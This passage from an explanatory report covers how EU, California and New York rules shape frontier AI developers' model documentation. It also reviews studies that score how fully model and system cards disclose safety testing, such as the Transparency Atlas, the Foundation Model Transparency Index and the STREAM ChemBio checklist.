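| | Model Documentation Form | Safety and Security Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, except free open-source ones without systemic risk | The most advanced models, those with systemic risk |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and companies building on the model, on request | The AI Office, before release |
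| Contents | License, technical details, uses, datasets, computing power, energy use | The model's systemic risks, the analysis of them, safeguards, and reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| Updates | The developer keeps it current and stores it for at least ten years | When the case for accepting the risk weakens, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| What the public sees | Nothing required; publication encouraged | A summary, in some cases |

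The form resembles an old-fashioned model card, and it includes facts that developers often keep out of their public documents, such as computing power. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes publishing the form as encouraged, not required, so a developer could fill in every field and still publish a model card that is vague about its data.

The Model Report is closer to the severe-risk part of a system card. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must submit it before they put a model on the market. According to Georgetown University's research center CSET, the risk process behind it also applies before a significant update to an existing model, so a point release can require a Model Report. OpenAI's conditions for skipping a six-monthly update follow the code closely.

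The public gets less information than the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company has to publish a summary of the Model Report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive details. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed. Two models with equally sparse public documents could therefore have very different reports on file at the AI Office.

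### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed wide duties "without adequate specificity", and she agreed on changes with lawmakers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Developers don't have to comply until January 1, 2027.

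New York's frontier AI law closely follows SB 53 in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It imposes some duties on all frontier developers and heavier ones on large developers, which must publish a safety framework and keep to it. Developers must also file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

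For these documents, the most important difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's law may be who can fill in the details. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April alert from the law firm Wiley. Wiley considers some of the Act's provisions a marked departure from California's. If the office can specify how much detail a report needs, or when a model update needs a report, developers would probably follow its rules everywhere, because few would want to write a separate card for New York.

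Illinois has also passed a law of this kind. All three states have focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a national law could still change the requirements.

### Frameworks written for compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework for legal compliance alongside their older safety policies. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law. OpenAI's equivalent is the Frontier Governance Framework.

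The split helps the companies because SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its published framework. A company that puts ambitious goals in that framework risks a penalty if it misses them. With two documents, it can make firm commitments in the framework and experiment in the other. But readers may not know which promises the state can enforce. A company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can still face a penalty, whichever policy it was describing.

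*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares several of these policies and describes the steps from a concern about a model to a statement in its card. The developer sets thresholds, runs tests, designs safeguards, reviews the evidence internally and then discloses part of it. The compliance frameworks mostly govern the steps before disclosure. Like SB 53, OpenAI's framework does not specify which public document to use.

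Developers without such a policy can start from a template. METR (2025), an organization that tests AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the EU code and placed it in the public domain.

### One addendum under each set of rules

Suppose OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in January 2027 with the same four-page addendum it wrote in November 2025. The release changed the model's tone and reasoning time, and OpenAI carried over the biology rating from GPT-5. Assume the model is large enough for California's law to cover it and counts as a systemic risk under EU law.

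| Rules | When they would apply | What they would require |
|---|---|---|
| White House pledge | If the release is "significant" and in scope | Safety tests, limitations, societal effects, results of adversarial testing |
| Seoul commitments | If the model counts as frontier AI | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, in any document |
| SB 53 | If the model is new or "substantially modified" | The basic facts, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, results, outside testing and other steps |
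| EU documentation form | For any covered model | Current entries in the form; nothing in the addendum |
| EU Model Report | If the change undermines the existing case for accepting the risk | An updated report to the AI Office, and possibly a public summary |
| RAISE Act | Probably in much the same cases as SB 53 | A similar public report, subject to New York's rules |

OpenAI could argue that a friendlier tone is not a substantial modification. The lower behavior scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking don't amount to a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI saw no plausible chance of a High rating in hacking. The argument would be much weaker for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI rated much closer to High. The outcome would depend largely on the test in OpenAI's own framework.

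If SB 53 did apply, it's unclear how much of the required information the addendum could leave to the GPT-5 card. The law accepts information published "as part of a larger document". An appendix inside an existing card, like the one for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, seems to qualify. A separate addendum that refers readers to another card is less clear, because the required summaries might be spread over two documents with different dates. OpenAI could avoid this by copying a few paragraphs into the addendum.

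The carried-over biology rating raises a different question, because SB 53 requires a summary of assessments of risk "from the frontier model" and OpenAI had based this rating on tests of GPT-5. But the statute refers to assessments done under the developer's framework, and OpenAI's framework allows it to skip new tests in some cases. A court might accept a clear explanation of why the old results still apply, but it would have more reason to object if the developer presented them as tests of the new model.

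The hacking tests are probably the easiest part to defend, even without scores, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 itself and the law requires only a summary of the results.

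## What studies have measured about safety content

Neither California nor the EU requires a particular kind of public document, so the only way to find out what developers disclose is to read and score the documents. Several research teams have done this since 2025. Most scored a company, or everything it had published about a model, so their results give only indirect evidence about the effect of choosing one kind of document over another.

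### Which safety topics the documents cover

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documents for five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and the license under eight. Anyone who searches these documents for a single heading will miss much of the relevant text.

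More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated scoring system and applied it to 50 models. For each item on a list, the system searches the web for anything public about the model. Three language models then independently label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. The items add up to 100 points:

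| Section | Points |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation, such as jailbreaks, made-up answers and deception | 25 |
| Critical risk, such as weapons, hacking and child safety | 20 |
| Model details | 15 |
| Training data | 15 |
| Intended use | 10 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 |
| Hardware, software and energy use | 5 |
| Risk mitigations | 4 |

The first two sections carry 45 points, so a research paper that leaves out both can't score above 55, or above 51 if it also leaves out safeguards. A document that covered only the three safety sections could score no more than 49. Google's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro would earn at most 22 points for its coverage of weapons, hacking, manipulation, deception and safeguards. The report also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the list has no item for that.

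xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Across all the models, the biggest losses were 148 points for deception, 124 for made-up answers and 116 for child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. The developers therefore missed about 74% of the available points on deception, 62% on made-up answers and 58% on child safety.

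These scores can't isolate the effect of document type, because the system pools model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. A developer gets the same credit for a jailbreak result in a system card as for one in a blog post that few customers will find. The labels also depend more on how much a developer wrote about a test than on how good the test was. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a different way to organize test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of rigorous testing.

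The scores may also be imprecise. The paper describes a list of 23 items, but its table of weights has 36. It also doesn't compare the language models' votes with human judgments, and all three models may make the same mistake.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing documents of the same kind. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, they analyzed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific fields, and only 106 referred to an acceptable-use policy. They also counted words associated with risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

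A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in these word counts. The developer seemed to matter much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Chae and colleagues also mapped the cards by text similarity, and cards from the same developer tended to cluster.

This is good evidence that using the same format doesn't lead developers to disclose the same things. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because a vague warning can contain as many keywords as a test result. For example, 256 cards contained a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but that doesn't mean anyone tested those models for such risks. Also, 96 of the 500 models are Qwen models. If Alibaba copies text from one card to the next, those 96 cards may reflect only a few decisions about what to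 disclose.

### Company scores and the documents behind them

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. Google and xAI scored zero on describing their data. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from new indicators, since only nine stayed the same.

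Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google was not counted because it published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after launch. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

The index doesn't score documents, but its results can be set beside the main document for each model, as the Future of Life Institute identified it in July 2025:

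| Model | Main document | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Information about the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | System card | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| o3 | System card | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Short model card, then a technical report | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 4 | Model card | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Technical report | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Grok 3 | None found | 0% | 0% | 0% |

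The scores broadly match what each kind of document is for. The two companies with long system cards did best on risks and safeguards and poorly on model information, and DeepSeek's results were the reverse. But DeepSeek and Meta also released their models' weights, so they had much less reason to keep the architecture secret. IBM, which released its weights too, scored 100% on both risks and model information, so a company can do well on both.

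Some of the information behind the scores was not in any card. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, filled in a report for the index and could disclose new facts there. Wan and colleagues used public sources to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

xAI shows how much the result depends on the method. It scored 14 out of 100 on the index and about 80% in the Atlas, though both studies came out in December 2025. The index assessed Grok 3, which had no card, while the Atlas team reviewed Grok 4.1, which had one, so xAI's decision to start publishing cards probably explains some of the difference. The weights explain some of it too. Ten of the index's indicators are about the model's risks and built-in safeguards, and 34 are about data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

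In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta listed the categories of harmful behavior it had tried to prevent. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues found no similar list for that model anywhere. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the missing report in explaining such changes.

A developer can disclose less while still publishing the same kind of document. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the o3 system card.

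### How fully developers report a single test

Even a detailed section on biological weapons may leave out facts readers need to interpret the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers who follow it report, for example, how many questions the test had, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how well human experts did. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organization, which then confirms it publicly. The checklist does not assess the quality of the test itself.

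Three of its authors applied the checklist to documents from spring 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the system cards for o3 and Claude 4 and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the criteria that each document at least partly met for each test:

| Document | Best-reported test | Share |
|---|---|---|
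| o3 system card | 11 of 20 applicable criteria | 55% |
| Claude 4 system card | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The system cards did about twice as well as the short model card, but with only one document per company, the difference could come from the company or the format. Reporting also varied within the o3 card, where OpenAI's account of another test met only 8 of 22 criteria.

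Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same test, which asks about problems in virology experiments. Only Google gave margins of error for its result, and it was the only one that left out a human score. In the Gemini card, Google compared the model's scores on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three tests and might have matched them on the other three. Google could have included those scores without making the card noticeably longer.

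The way OpenAI ran the virology test for the o3 card hid an improvement over the older o1. OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer, and both scored 59%. After the card came out, SecureBio, which created the test, published a recommendation to use a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer version, but a reader who didn't know that this version might no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

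All three documents failed to meet the same seven criteria. The developers didn't include sample questions, full details of how they got the best performance from the model, or a clear statement of which results would have changed their conclusions. A longer document can still omit this information.

The study is small and covers only question-based tests in one area of risk. Reed and colleagues also had to use their own judgment, though they invited the companies to object before finalizing the scores. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time, and later documents partly support this. In the GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, OpenAI states the experts' score it used as a threshold for laboratory knowledge.

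### What page counts can show

The Future of Life Institute also counted how many pages of each document covered safety. The shares below include pages on behavior tests and severe risks, as well as any separate sections on alignment or outside testing.

| Document | Total pages | Pages on safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 system card | 122 | 75.5 | 62% |
| o3 and o4-mini system card | 31.5 | 28 | 89% |
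| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview model card | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Llama 4 model card | 14.5 | 3 | 21% |
| Grok 3 | No card | | |

Anthropic's document had the most pages on safety, but OpenAI devoted a larger share of its card to safety. Most newer documents are longer. Safety takes up about 28% of the Grok 4.6 card and at most 68% of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, not counting model welfare. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is entirely about severe risks, so its share can't be compared with these.

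Free Systems, which turned the documents for 28 models into a set of trading cards, puts the document for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or about 70 pages at 400 words a page. Nearly all of it is about safety, if that includes health advice and factual errors. The word count depends on when it was taken, because OpenAI (2026) added appendices to the document in September.

Comparing document lengths by model is also risky in the Free Systems collection. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have separate entries but share one system card, so adding up the entries would count the same pages twice. GPT-5.1 Thinking has an entry, but its own document was only a four-page addendum. DeepSeek V4-Pro's main document is a research paper with no safety section. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 models, so an average for the whole set would mostly reflect those two companies.

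Length is also a weak measure of evidence. OpenAI's o3 card had eight pages on hacking tests, and the Future of Life Institute rated the level of detail as moderate. Google covered the subject in three pages of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card and got a high rating. Google had already described many of its tests in separate research papers, so the card could be short without hiding its methods.

The biology section of Anthropic's system card took up 16 pages and OpenAI's took up four, but the best-reported test in each met 11 of the STREAM criteria. Anthropic used much of the extra space to report more kinds of tests, including a trial with human participants. That is valuable evidence, but readers can't tell from the page count alone whether a section reports several kinds of tests or explains a single test at length.

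Many pages may also repeat an earlier card. When thezvi reviewed Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he skipped material that had changed little since the cards for three earlier models. The next card in that series was about 100 pages shorter. Readers would have to compare the two cards to find out whether the shorter one left out important results.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about reports by outside evaluators, notes that detailed reports take more work to write and review and are more likely to expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets. It recommends detailed public reports at least once a quarter, but emphasizes clear promises about what evaluators will disclose more than length. It also calls for a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

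### Comparing documents item by item

To isolate the effect of document type, researchers would need to compare different kinds of documents from the same developer about the same model family. They could draw a fixed list of items from the STREAM criteria for severe-risk tests and the Atlas's topics for everyday behavior. For each item, they would record whether each document gives a result for the new model, refers to a result for an older one, or does neither.

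Suppose they check 20 items in a full system card and in an addendum for a later version:

| What the document provides | Full card | Addendum |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the model it covers | 17 | 6 |
| A reference to a result for an older model | 0 | 10 |
| Nothing | 3 | 4 |

If the researchers counted only results for the new model, the full card would have 17 and the addendum 6. If they also followed the addendum's references to the base document, the addendum would have 16. Neither count is enough by itself, because the first leaves out useful information in the base document and the second treats ten older results as if they described the new model. Reporting both would show how much of the addendum's information is in the base document and how much of that may be out of date.

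Researchers could usefully try this on the GPT-6 series, although its documents cover different models, some of which OpenAI may have tested less thoroughly. Google's two documents on Gemini 3 Pro avoid this problem because they cover the same model. Similar pairs from other companies could help show whether the pattern holds beyond Google.

At least two people should score each document independently. Wan and colleagues did this for their index and disagreed on about 11% of their initial scores, even with yes-or-no indicators. Scorers would also need each developer's list of the tests it ran to interpret the blanks in the table.
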